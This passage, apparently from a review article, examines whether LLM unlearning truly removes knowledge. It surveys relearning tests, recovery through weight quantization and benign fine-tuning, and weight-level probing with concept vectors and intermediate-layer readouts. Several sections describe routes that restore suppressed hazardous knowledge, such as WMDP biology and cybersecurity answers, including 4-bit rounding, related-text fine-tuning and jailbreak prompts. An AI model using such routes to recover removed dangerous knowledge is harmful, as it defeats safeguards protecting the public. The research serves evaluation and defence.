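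They unlearned the facts as plain sentences, such as "Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975", but retrained and tested the model with four-option questions. Unlearning should remove a fact in whatever form it appears, so a method that worked only on the sentences would not be good enough.

The facts in T and V must be independent. If T included the year in which Juan Carlos became king and V asked who became King of Spain in 1975, retraining would simply teach the answer. Deeb and Roger built four datasets with this in mind:

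| Dataset | Content | Why T should not help with V |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Knowing one event's exact year rarely gives away another's |
| MMLU | General-knowledge questions | T and V come from different groups of subjects |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP | The researchers removed questions that overlapped or relied on the same skill |
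| Random Birthdays | Invented people and their birth years | A computer generated the names and years at random |

To build WMDP-Deduped, the researchers started with 3,260 questions and used software to measure how similar the questions were. They set the threshold so strictly that most of the questions they discarded were not duplicates, then checked by hand that the closest remaining pairs were about different facts.

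The researchers could directly test whether the facts in T reveal those in V only for the birthdays. They retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays on T, and its best score on V was 31.2%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing. The best of several dozen results on a few hundred questions will usually be above average by luck, so retraining taught the model little or nothing about V. The same check for the other datasets would need an oracle model, pretrained without the facts.

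### How much came back

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and random incorrect answer (RIA), which trains the model on false versions of each fact. For Juan Carlos, these would say he became king in 1971, 1973 or 1978, the wrong options in the question.

For the main results, Deeb and Roger chose settings under which the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on the retain set. RMU and gradient difference clearly lowered the scores on the forgotten facts, and RIA lowered them less. After retraining, the scores on all three sets of pretrained facts returned close to their original levels. Deeb and Roger found the same pattern with the RMU model that Li and colleagues had published, so the result doesn't depend on how Deeb and Roger applied RMU themselves.

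They summarised each result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after retraining

The original model also gets the same retraining, because practice with the question format can raise its score. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) later repeated the test with a chat version of Llama 3 8B in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*. The original model scored 63.2% on Years without retraining, while two unlearned models reached 68.3% after retraining. Dividing by 63.2% would give a recovery rate of 108%.

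For pretrained facts, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods. If the original model scored 75% after retraining, for example, an unlearned model with a rate of 88% would score 66%. But a model that guessed every answer would score 25%, a recovery rate of 33%. If we count only accuracy above guessing, the unlearned model would recover 41 of the original's 50 points, or 82%. Most of the knowledge therefore returned, although the 88% rate slightly overstates how much.

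For the invented birthdays, the recovery rate was below 35% with gradient difference and RIA. If the original model scored 95% just after memorising them, a 35% rate would mean a score of about 33% for the unlearned model. The model that had never seen the birthdays scored 31.2%, so the two would be barely distinguishable.

### The mistake in the birthday data

The 2024 version of the paper reported that the birthdays came back too, so the result seemed to hold for all four datasets. Then a reviewer for ICLR, a machine learning conference, asked whether any names appeared twice. Deeb and Roger found a few that did, with different birthdays. They replaced the duplicates with new people and ran the experiments again, and most of the birthdays no longer returned after gradient difference or RIA.

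Some names appeared twice, and a random split could put the same name in both T and V, so the two sets were not fully independent. But the two entries for a name gave different years, so it isn't obvious why a few duplicates made such a difference. The other three datasets were unaffected.

Another of Deeb and Roger's experiments suggests that the corrected result isn't just due to retraining being bad at recovering invented birthdays. They taught a model a set of birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so whatever the first half had stored was still there. They also trained the model to keep other random birthdays, so it couldn't succeed by hiding all birthdays alike.

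The model's accuracy fell to 32% on the birthdays it was meant to forget and to 72% on those it was meant to keep. Retraining it on some of the forgotten birthdays raised its accuracy on the held-out ones to 92%. The test can therefore recover invented birthdays that have only been hidden, even though this hiding had to distinguish one person from another. Ordinary unlearning may still hide them in a way that retraining doesn't reverse.

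Guo and colleagues' experiments gave mixed results. After gradient ascent, their Llama model scored 23.5% on the birthdays, and retraining brought it back to 87.2%. Gradient difference and RIA lowered the score only to 64.9% and 61.7%, and retraining raised it to 80.2% and 73.8%. With the same two methods, a second model, Zephyr-7B, scored 46.5% and 47.5% after retraining, about half its original 96.1%. Guo and colleagues don't say whether they used the corrected birthdays. The disagreement could come from the duplicates, or from differences in the models and in how strongly the researchers applied each method.

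### Benchmarks built on invented facts

Much research on unlearning uses invented facts. The best-known example is TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a set of questions and answers about 200 authors who don't exist. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors, then try to make it forget some of them. This setup is practical because no other text contains the facts, and because researchers can make a comparison model with little compute by fine-tuning a fresh copy on only the remaining authors.

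However, developers usually want to remove knowledge that a model learned in pretraining. *PULSE* (2025) points out that TOFU and MUSE, another common benchmark, test only knowledge added by fine-tuning. Recently added facts may fade during any further training, so *SoK* warns that researchers could mistake ordinary forgetting for successful unlearning.

Deeb and Roger's corrected result suggests that success on such a benchmark may not carry over to pretrained facts. Their comparison is weak on its own because the birthdays, unlike the other facts, were invented, random and learned last. A random birthday might be easier to erase because it has few connections to anything else in the model. But the exact year of a historical event is also fairly isolated, and those years came back. Language models can also memorise random strings, such as phone numbers, from a few appearances in pretraining,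 so randomness alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing matched sets of facts in models that handle both images and text. The sets include real faces matched with synthetic identities, and real landmarks matched with fictitious ones. During unlearning, knowledge of the invented facts, which came from fine-tuning, collapsed much faster than knowledge of the real ones, which came from pretraining. The invented facts were therefore easier to suppress, but this doesn't show that the weights had lost them.

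Repetition may matter as well. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) reports that when small GPT-2 models were trained from scratch on invented biographies, the biographies that appeared more often were harder to unlearn. The same held for real facts in OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. A well-known event may appear in thousands of pretraining documents, in many wordings.

A good score on TOFU is therefore useful evidence about facts added late in training, but a developer can't use it to determine whether the same method will remove something the model learned from the web.

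### Could the retraining still be teaching the answers?

Feng and colleagues challenged the assumption that questions about different people are independent. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of TOFU's 200 authors, then fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions. The model's accuracy rose significantly on questions about other authors, whom it had never encountered. The questions must have contained patterns that helped it choose the right answer. For instance, if the right option tended to be longer or more detailed, a model could learn to pick it without knowing anything about the author.

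A held-out test based on TOFU could therefore make it look as if facts had returned when the model had only learned to guess better. Deeb and Roger ruled out a large effect of this kind for the birthdays by checking a model that had never seen them, but they had no such model for the pretrained facts. Even so, the patterns would have to be very strong to explain the results for those facts. If the patterns raised a model with no knowledge from 25% to 40%, and the original model scored 75%, the recovery rate would be 53%, far below 88%.

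Feng and colleagues also found that the result of retraining depends on how researchers read the model's answer. When they took the most probable letter from A to D, retraining restored most of the original accuracy on WMDP biology. When they compared the probabilities of each answer's full text instead, it restored much less, particularly after NPO. This is a good reason to distrust a low score on a single format, but there is less reason to doubt a high score because guessing can't explain it.

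### Would real removal leave a gap?

In an online discussion of the paper, a reader suggested that the test might be too strict. Even if a perfect tool removed everything about Harry Potter from a model, it might leave a gap in exactly the shape of what was removed. With a little retraining on the books, the model might then recover the rest of the story, and the test would wrongly indicate that the knowledge had been there all along.

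Another participant doubted that a gap like this should count as removal. If a little fine-tuning can recover the missing facts from it, someone misusing the model might do the same. Suppose unlearning replaced every fact about Harry Potter with its opposite. The model would give no correct answers, but anyone who noticed the pattern could recover the truth by reversing its answers.

Deeb and Roger's definition gives a firmer answer for isolated facts. If a model reliably recovers 1948 and not 1949 after other facts are retaught, something in its weights must still depend on the correct year. The mutual information between the weights and the year is then not zero, and the knowledge remains in the weights in another form.

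The objection has more force for a story, because one fact helps a model infer another. Retraining on some chapters of a novel could teach a model enough to guess what happens in the others. Giving an oracle the same retraining would show how much of the recovery came from such guesses. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) sets a similar standard. Ideally, a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data should not learn that data from harmless text, whereas unlearned models tend to recover it.

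### What a low score leaves open

Deeb and Roger state that a low score after retraining does not guarantee that the facts were removed. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on T might not restore the facts in V. Another method might hide the facts behind a password, so that the model gave them only when the prompt contained the password. If that method also resisted fine-tuning, the test could fail to detect the facts even if all of them were still in the weights.

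A low score can also mean that the tester chose poor fine-tuning settings. Deeb and Roger tested a model treated with RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal handling of harmful material to make fine-tuning difficult. They searched a wider range of learning rates and training lengths than in their other experiments, and found settings that raised accuracy on the held-out questions to the level of the original model after fine-tuning. A tester who tried only a few settings might have concluded that RepNoise had worked.

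*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) shows how much the results of such tests can depend on how the retraining is done. In its experiments on TOFU, very small training steps recovered almost nothing, and very large ones destroyed the model. Three of the five optimizers (the rules that turn errors into changes to the weights) failed as attacks. Retraining on the forgotten examples recovered much more than retraining on substitutes, but the forgotten examples contain the answers.

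### Why the facts return, and newer methods that resist the test

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, offer an explanation for Deeb and Roger's results. Suppose a developer trains a model to stop completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The model can get worse at this completion by losing the fact, or by losing its grasp of what "capital" means or how such sentences continue. Sondej and Yang estimated that unlearning the French capital weakened the model's knowledge of the Spanish capital 84% as much as its knowledge of the French one. Retraining on other capitals would then repair the shared knowledge, and the model would answer "Paris" again because it had never lost the fact.

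Sondej and Yang ran 50 unlearning experiments and found that retraining mostly reversed only the unlearning done after the model's general performance had begun to suffer. The damage could be as small as a 0.1% rise in loss on the retain set. They blame the poor results of earlier methods on Deeb and Roger's 5% allowance, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because Deeb and Roger measured accuracy rather than loss. A stricter limit wouldn't have made those methods work. When Sondej and Yang held two existing methods to a similar 0.1% limit, neither lowered the score on the facts to be forgotten by more than about one percentage point.

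*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a case of such repair. Gradient ascent damaged Zephyr-7B so badly that its general accuracy fell to 26%. Retraining raised that to 55% and recovered 17 percentage points on the forgotten material. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, three similarly damaged models stayed broken. Among models that still worked, those with the best results before retraining tended to recover the most.

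Sondej and Yang's remedy, CIR, filters out internal patterns that many texts share before it calculates each change to the weights, so that unlearning acts mainly on what is specific to the target fact. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, added a similar filter to the unlearning loss and ran the held-out test on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten facts, before and after retraining on other facts:

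| Dataset | Original model | RMU | CIR with the added filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 68.4% | 33.0% → 64.3% | 25.9% → 30.9% |
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 22.8% → 26.4% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% → 54.6% | 25.9% → 31.6% |

RMU again did poorly. The combined method still scored close to chance after retraining and kept general knowledge almost intact, with MMLU scores of 63.8% to 64.7%, compared with 65.1% originally. Guo and colleagues also developed a method that resists this retraining. It takes the layers that seem to hold most of the target knowledge, puts them back into the original model and unlearns them there, so that changes in other layers can't hide what they contain. With this method, Llama scored 36.0% on Years after retraining and Zephyr scored 28.5%.

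Pretrained facts therefore don't always return. The newest methods' low scores could mean that they removed much of the information, which earlier methods clearly had not. But the WMDP results may be based on few questions. Sondej and Yang's filtered set, whose procedure Xiao and colleagues followed, had 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions, and a fifth of either is at most about 40. Random guessing on 40 four-option questions would score between about 12% and 38% in 19 cases out of 20.

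Xiao and colleagues also derived a formula for how retraining undoes unlearning. They divided the model's internal activity into directions, ranked by how much the activity varies along each of them. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of a change that retraining reverses is about

1 − e^(−c·σ²·T)

where σ² is the variance along the direction, T is here the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If c·σ²·T is 3, retraining reverses 95% of the change. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3% in the same number of steps. Older methods mostly alter the high-variance directions, while the new filter pushes the changes into the others.

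By this formula, undoing the same share of a change there would take a hundred times as many steps. Xiao and colleagues argue that even unlimited retraining would fail, because its effects on these directions average out across many examples. Their argument is about an attacker who retrains on other facts. It doesn't show that the answers are missing from the weights, and they didn't test whether jailbreaks could still extract the answers.

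## Knowledge that returns by accident: rounding the weights and unrelated training

Unlearned knowledge can also return when nobody is trying to recover it. Users may round a model's weights so that it fits on a smaller computer, or fine-tune it for a task of their own, and either step can undo the unlearning.

### Rounding the weights

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a smaller set of values so that it can be stored in fewer bits. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits.

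Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested what rounding the weights does to unlearned models. They used two 7-billion-weight models from the MUSE benchmark. The benchmark's makers had fine-tuned one on BBC news articles and the other on the Harry Potter books. Neither model was pretrained on these texts, so a copy fine-tuned only on the retain set could serve as the oracle.

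The researchers unlearned the texts with gradient ascent and NPO, each alone and with one of two retain terms. One term was the retain loss used in gradient difference, and the other was a penalty for changing the model's probabilities on the retain set. They then rounded the weights to 4 bits without any further training. The table shows how closely the models' output matched the right text, out of 100, before and after rounding:

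| Model | Answers about the news articles | Harry Potter text, word for word |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 → 54.4 | 99.8 → 85.3 |
| Oracle | 33.1 → 36.0 | 14.3 → 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 28.9 → 50.1 | 0.0 → 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent with penalty | 27.1 → 50.9 | 13.0 → 75.6 |
| NPO with retain loss | 46.1 → 51.4 | 0.4 → 66.0 |
| NPO with penalty | 36.6 → 53.7 | 12.4 → 70.9 |

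Without a retain term, gradient ascent scored zero before and after rounding, but only because it had destroyed the model.

Zhang and colleagues report that, across the four methods in the table, the models kept an average of 21% of the forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding. If we average their scores for questions and word-for-word recall on both datasets, and compare each model with the original at the same precision, we get similar figures of 23% and 86%. But rounding harms the original too, so the rounded models kept 62% when compared with the unrounded original.

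These percentages also overstate how much the unlearned models had retained before rounding, because the oracle gets 52% of the original's score on the news questions even though it wasn't trained on the articles. The oracle is a more informative baseline, and after rounding, all four unlearned models scored at least 14 points above it on those questions.

The simplest form of rounding is a fixed calculation on the weights alone, so it can discard information but can't add any. If a passage reappears after rounding, and the oracle can't produce it, the unlearned weights must have contained it. This evidence avoids the main objection to relearning tests, which is that the fine-tuning may have taught the model the answers.

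Rounding a model's weights loses detail, mostly the changes made by unlearning, so the knowledge can return. Printing and scanning a badly redacted PDF also loses detail, but it removes the hidden text.

Rounding to 8 bits made little difference in these experiments. Two 4-bit methods that use sample text to reduce rounding errors brought back about as much unlearned knowledge as simple 4-bit rounding. On another benchmark, about famous people, refusal training had lowered a model's score on questions from 76 to 26, and 4-bit rounding raised it to 47.

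### Why small changes disappear

In the simplest method, the distance between grid points is

step = largest weight ÷ 2^(N−1)

where N is the number of bits and the largest weight is the one furthest from zero in its group. Suppose that weight is 0.8. The step is then 0.8 ÷ 8 = 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.8 ÷ 128 = 0.00625 at 8 bits. If unlearning moves another weight from 0.42 to 0.44, rounding has these effects:

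| Precision | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 8 bits | 0.41875 | 0.4375 |
| 4 bits | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Rounding to 4 bits erases the change. Some small changes survive, because a weight that moves from 0.44 to 0.46 crosses the halfway point and rounds to 0.5 instead of 0.4. If weights are spread evenly between grid points 0.1 apart, about one in five changes of 0.02 will cross a halfway point, and about one in a hundred changes of 0.001 will.

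Developers keep changes to the weights small to protect the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues note that popular unlearning benchmarks use learning rates of at most 0.00001, about a thirtieth of the peak rate at which Meta trained Llama 3 8B. The retain term limits these changes further. Rounding the weights then removes the side effects of unlearning along with the unlearning itself. After rounding, one news model's score on material it was supposed to keep rose from 23 to 46.

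The size of the changes may not be the whole explanation. The MUSE models had learned the news articles and the books at the same low learning rate, yet most of that knowledge survived rounding. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, argue that unlearning is also unusually fragile because it ends at a point where even a slight change to the weights greatly changes the model's performance on the forget set. Near such a point, a change of size d in the weights changes the loss by roughly ½·H·d², where H measures how sharply the loss curves. If H is 100 times larger for the forget set than for the retain set, the same rounding error changes the loss on the forget set about 100 times as much. Both explanations can be true, and both require the knowledge to be in the weights before rounding.

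### Unlearning that survives rounding

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, SURE, raises the learning rate tenfold but changes only the parts of the model that most affect the forget loss. On the Harry Potter books, it cut word-for-word recall after rounding from 66 to 0 for NPO with the retain loss, and from 76 to 16 for gradient ascent with the penalty. The larger changes did more damage elsewhere. One rounded model's score on retained material fell from 50 to 35, and another's already low score on a general trivia test fell to zero.

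SURE also left traces of the news articles in the weights. The researchers ran a statistical test of whether a model's outputs show more familiarity with the forgotten articles than with similar articles outside its training data. The oracle scores 0 by definition, and the original model scored −99.8. After SURE and rounding, the models still scored between −96 and −100, although their answers about the articles were no better than the oracle's.

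Wang and colleagues' method simulates rounding during unlearning and changes only a few layers. With NPO and the retain loss, their news model after rounding scored 37 on retained material, compared with 32 for SURE, and forgot roughly as much. Their SURE figures are identical to those Zhang and colleagues published, so this comparison isn't an independent test of SURE.

Other recent methods also hold up well after rounding. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) kept recall below or close to the oracle's after 4-bit rounding on both MUSE datasets. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, including on WMDP, though 4-bit rounding reduced general ability somewhat. These results show that unlearning changed the weights enough to outlast rounding, but even a large change can hide knowledge without deleting it.

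### Fine-tuning on harmless text

The 2024 experiments with RMU had already shown that fine-tuning on ordinary web text could restore WMDP scores. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied "benign relearning", in which the new training text is harmless and doesn't contain the forgotten answers. They presented it as an attack and chose texts related to the forgotten material, but someone could train on similar texts without intending to restore that material.

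In their clearest experiment, they fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model to memorise eight paragraphs of a Harry Potter novel, then made it unlearn them. Next they fine-tuned it on GPT-4's general description of the three main characters, which contained none of the excerpt. The model began to reproduce parts of the excerpt word for word. Fine-tuning on the same description had no such effect on a model that hadn't memorised the excerpt. The overlap between that model's output and the true text was 0.145 before and 0.141 after. A novel's exact sentences can't be worked out from a description of its characters, so the unlearned weights must still have held them.

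In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues retrained an unlearned model on text that mentioned one book by each of TOFU's invented authors, then asked it to name their other books. It succeeded in 20% to 40% of cases, depending on how long it was retrained, while a model that had never seen the authors always failed. For one author, the model gave a made-up title after 15 steps, the right title after 30, and a garbled version of the title in the retraining text after 48, so a check only at the end would have missed the recovery.

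For WMDP, the training text was background articles on the same subjects, with direct answers filtered out. Training on these articles raised the multiple-choice score from 25% to 48% after gradient ascent and from 31% to 48% after RMU, close to the original 52%. However, the RMU model mostly repeated a single token when it had to write out its answers. These results are weaker evidence than those from the novel, because the articles may have helped the model work out some answers and there was no oracle to measure that.

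Unlearning that withstands rounding may not withstand this kind of training. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Barros et al., 2026) recommends freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones, a technique called LoRA, because the changes are then large enough to survive 4-bit rounding. Hu and colleagues had found LoRA unlearning easy to reverse. In their WMDP test, it lowered a model's answer quality from 5.9 out of 10 to 1.7, and fine-tuning on the background articles raised the score to 5.2.

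### Similar topics or similar sentences?

Hu and colleagues thought related text revives knowledge through associations. To test this, they trained a model on lists of names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" often appeared together, then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. They then retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony". "Mark" came back every time after 17 steps if the pair had originally appeared seven times per list, but never came back if the pair had appeared only once.

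*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a benchmark with three sets of retraining text, graded by how close they were to the unlearned topic. For Harry Potter, these were passages about Harry, passages about wizards and magic in general, and Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless Latin filler text. More knowledge seemed to return when the retraining text was closer to the topic.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* disputes this explanation. The three sets of text differed in size, so one pass through a larger set meant more training. When the researchers gave each set the same number of training steps and took the best result, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter experiment, even Lorem Ipsum restored about as much knowledge as the passages about Harry.

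They then separated topic from sentence structure. They made a Llama 2 model forget ten TOFU authors, then tested it on questions that gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. One retraining set had other questions about the same authors, for example about their genres or awards. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test questions. The table shows how often the model then gave the forgotten name:

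| Retraining steps | Same authors, different questions | Different authors, similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

An oracle scored 0% throughout with either set, so neither taught the answers. The names that returned must have been in the unlearned weights.

The researchers explain this by dividing each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and a keyword, the name itself. The forget set repeated the template many times, so unlearning suppressed it more strongly than the names. Retraining on similar sentences restored the template, which led the model to produce the name again. To confirm this, they gave the unlearned model the opening words of the answer without any retraining, and it completed the answer with the correct name about 90% of the time.

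To fix this, they had GPT-4o reword the questions in the forget set before unlearning, so that no single template dominated. After 50 steps of unlearning with the varied questions, none of the names returned during retraining, and supplying the template no longer helped. The model also kept more of what it was supposed to remember, with its average score on the retain set rising from 0.16 to 0.31. But the retraining questions still followed the old template, so the test doesn't show whether the names would return if a user's text happened to resemble the new wordings.

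The two explanations conflict most directly over text that shares a topic but not a structure. In Hu and colleagues' WMDP test, background text in German raised the score to 44%, almost as high as English text did, while gibberish left it at 25%. Similar structure can't easily explain the German result, because German sentences don't closely match the English forget set. However, Hu and colleagues didn't try German text on an unrelated subject, so ordinary prose on any topic might have produced part of the gain.

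The TOFU comparison also has a weakness. The questions about the same authors supplied the name and required a fact, while the test supplied facts and required the name. This difference may partly explain why training on those questions revived no knowledge.

The experiment with lists of names suggests that the shared name and the shared form both matter. Japanese text ending in "Anthony", which shared the name but little else, brought the pair back 9% of the time, no more than gibberish did. Lists of women's names, which shared only the form, brought it back 20% of the time. English text ending in "Anthony" shared both and brought it back every time. The result fits Sondej and Yang's account, in which retraining repairs whatever the unlearning damaged. The damage would be to a template in TOFU and perhaps to broader knowledge of biology in WMDP.

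### When the new training data is only the retain set

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues show in *From Dormant to Deleted* that training on the retain set alone can bring back forgotten examples. They used image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch, and made them forget some unusual pictures of aeroplanes. The unlearned models classified about half of these pictures correctly, as did the oracle. After further training on only the retained pictures, several of the unlearned models got nearly all of them right, while the oracle stayed at about half. The effect was hard to detect with typical pictures, because the oracle recognised most of them anyway.

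The models that resisted recovery were those whose weights had moved furthest from the original. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore designed methods that move the weights further, and these resisted recovery much better. So unlearning that changes the weights only slightly seems vulnerable to further training as well as to rounding. But a large distance doesn't prove that the information is gone, because swapping two neurons along with all their connections moves the weights without changing what the model computes.

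## Reading the weights directly for traces of a concept

Researchers can translate some small groups of a language model's weights into words, then check whether unlearning changes those weights. Nobody can read a model's weights as completely as an inspector can read a PDF.

### A vector for Harry Potter

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked at the feed-forward layers of two open models, Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B. These layers process each token separately, and earlier research had linked them to the recall of facts. In Llama 2, the output of each feed-forward layer is a sum of 11,008 vectors:

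output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m₁₁₀₀₈v₁₁₀₀₈

Each v is a fixed vector of 4,096 weights. Each m is a number the model calculates from the text, and it sets how strongly the model uses the corresponding v.

To translate a vector into words, the researchers multiplied it by the table the model uses at its last step to score every token. Suppose the vector had only two numbers, (2, −1). If the table's entry for "wand" was (1.5, 0) and its entry for "bread" was (−0.5, 1), their scores would be 3 and −2. Using this vector would push the model toward "wand" and away from "bread".

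For some vectors, the highest-scoring tokens have an obvious theme. Vector 10,513 in layer 20 of Llama 2 gives "Harry", "Pot", "Hog", "Row", "Vol", "Ministry", "Herm", "wand" and "magic", several of which begin names from the Harry Potter books. A vector in layer 19 gives "streaming", "Prime", "watch" and "buffer", and the researchers labelled it Netflix.

Each model has 352,256 of these vectors, too many to read by hand. Hong and colleagues discarded 30% with a simple calculation and had GPT-4 rate how clearly the top 200 tokens of each remaining vector pointed to one specialised topic. They then reviewed the highest-rated vectors themselves and kept 375.

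A list of related words doesn't prove that the model uses the vector to answer questions. To test this, the researchers added random noise to one vector at a time and left all the other weights unchanged. They asked the model ten questions about the vector's concept and more questions about five unrelated concepts, then compared its answers with the ones it gave without the noise. They kept a vector only if the noise changed the answers about its own concept much more than the answers about the unrelated concepts. This left 285 "concept vectors", 105 in Llama 2 and 180 in OLMo.

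### What unlearning does to these vectors

Hong and colleagues then unlearned each concept with several methods and translated its vector again. They also tried damaging the vector directly with noise. The table shows some of the results for Llama 2. Token overlap is the number of tokens on both the old and new lists divided by the number on either. The last two columns show how closely the model's answers matched its original ones, where 1 means identical:

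| Method | Token overlap | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.988 | 0.119 | 0.169 |
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| RMU aimed at the vector's layer | 0.722 | 0.129 | 0.253 |
| MEMIT | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Direct damage | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

An overlap of 0.988 means that about 199 of the top 200 tokens stayed the same. The first four methods changed the model's answers drastically but left the vectors almost intact. This is unsurprising for RMU, which normally changes only a few fixed layers. But even a variant of NPO that could change only feed-forward weights had an overlap of 0.983. MEMIT, which edits individual facts in a few feed-forward layers, changed the vectors more.

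The models could still use the intact vectors. On ordinary questions about ten of the concepts, the average m for the concept's vector was 2.50 in the original Llama 2 and 2.14 after unlearning with gradient difference. Jailbreak text found by an automated search raised it to 3.51 in the unlearned model. So unlearning had slightly reduced the use of these vectors, and a jailbreak could reverse that.

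Direct damage was much more precise than the other methods, since answers about other concepts hardly changed. But the model kept more of its original answers about the target concept. Hong and colleagues suggest that other weights also hold knowledge of the concept, which is plausible because they damaged only one vector.

Stronger damage worked better on the ten concepts, which the researchers chose because the vectors held an unusually large share of the knowledge. Four handwritten jailbreak prompts then recovered almost nothing, while the model still answered questions about the other concepts fairly well. However, the published sample answers are mostly gibberish. Asked which school Harry Potter attends, the damaged model began "Harry Pot R P". An incoherent answer could mean the model has lost the fact or only that it can no longer express it.

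Even a damaged vector retained some information about the original, so removal was incomplete by the strict definition. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two averaged 0.194, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way. For two unrelated random vectors with the same number of dimensions, it would nearly always be within 0.04 of zero. Someone with a copy of the original model could therefore probably still match the damaged vector to the intact one.

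### Answers that appear halfway through the model

An inspector can also apply the same scoring table to the model's internal activity as it answers a question. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) did this in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* after using editing methods to delete single facts from GPT-J, an older open model. At some intermediate layers, the deleted answer was among the highest-scoring tokens, although it had disappeared by the last layer.

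The researchers counted an attack as successful if the right answer was among 20 candidates. They reasoned that a phone number isn't private if someone can narrow it down to a short list and try each one. After editing GPT-J to give a meaningless reply instead of the fact, they read the right answer from the intermediate layers 38% of the time, or 18% with only one candidate. In the worst case, with a different editing method and set of facts, they succeeded 89% of the time.

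Some successes with 20 candidates could be lucky guesses. If the question asks for a country, a list of 20 likely countries will often include the right one even if the model has lost the fact. The researchers could not measure how often this happened, but guessing is a less likely explanation for the 18%.

They then tried several defences. The table shows how often each attack found the answer within 20 candidates, using the editing method ROME on one set of facts. The first attack takes the top-scoring tokens at chosen layers, and the second takes those whose probability rises or falls most between layers. The third rewords the question and samples the model's ordinary answers:

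| What the edit trains the model to do | Top tokens | Biggest changes | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a meaningless reply | 37% | 38% | 29% |
| Make the true answer unlikely | 22% | 25% | 23% |
| Keep the answer out of the top tokens at chosen layers | 4% | 20% | 28% |
| Make all tokens about equally likely at chosen layers | 2% | 2% | 28% |
| Forget several wordings of the question | 56% | 61% | 29% |

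The third defence mostly stopped the attack it was designed for but was much weaker against the second attack. The fourth stopped both inspections, but an attacker could still recover the answer more than a quarter of the time by rewording the question. Training on several wordings didn't help when the attacker used new ones. More aggressive editing did help, but it reduced accuracy on related facts by about 28 percentage points.

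These early results come from editing one fact at a time, but newer unlearning methods also leave readable traces. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) found in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* that linear probes could still distinguish forgotten examples from others in a Llama model after all the major kinds of unlearning they tested.

### A network small enough to read

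In a large model, an inspector can interpret only some of the weights. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, avoided this problem by using two-layer networks. They trained each network to recognise whether a list of true-or-false inputs satisfied at least one of several rules. One rule might require inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 all to be true. After training, some neurons have large positive weights on exactly the inputs in a rule, so an inspector can read the rule from the weights.

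The researchers treated each rule as a concept and used three methods to make the networks unlearn one or two of the rules. The first was gradient ascent. In the second, called a task vector, they trained the network further on the unwanted rule, measured how its weights changed, and moved the original weights the opposite way. The third was distillation, in which a new network with random starting weights learned to imitate the old one using only examples of the other rules. They chose settings that stopped the networks recognising the unwanted rule, then retrained the networks on different examples.

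The table shows how far each method had moved the rule's weights before retraining, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated directions. It also shows how often the network regained the rule within 60 rounds of retraining:

| Method | Change in weights | Retrained on the forgotten rule | Retrained on all rules | Retrained on other rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 100% | 100% | 46% |
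| Task vector | 0.004 | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Gradient ascent and task vectors suppressed the rule with tiny changes, leaving its pattern readable in the weights. Retraining on other rules could bring it back, even when those rules shared no inputs with it. When they did share inputs, it came back more often, in 83% of cases after gradient ascent and in every case after a task vector.

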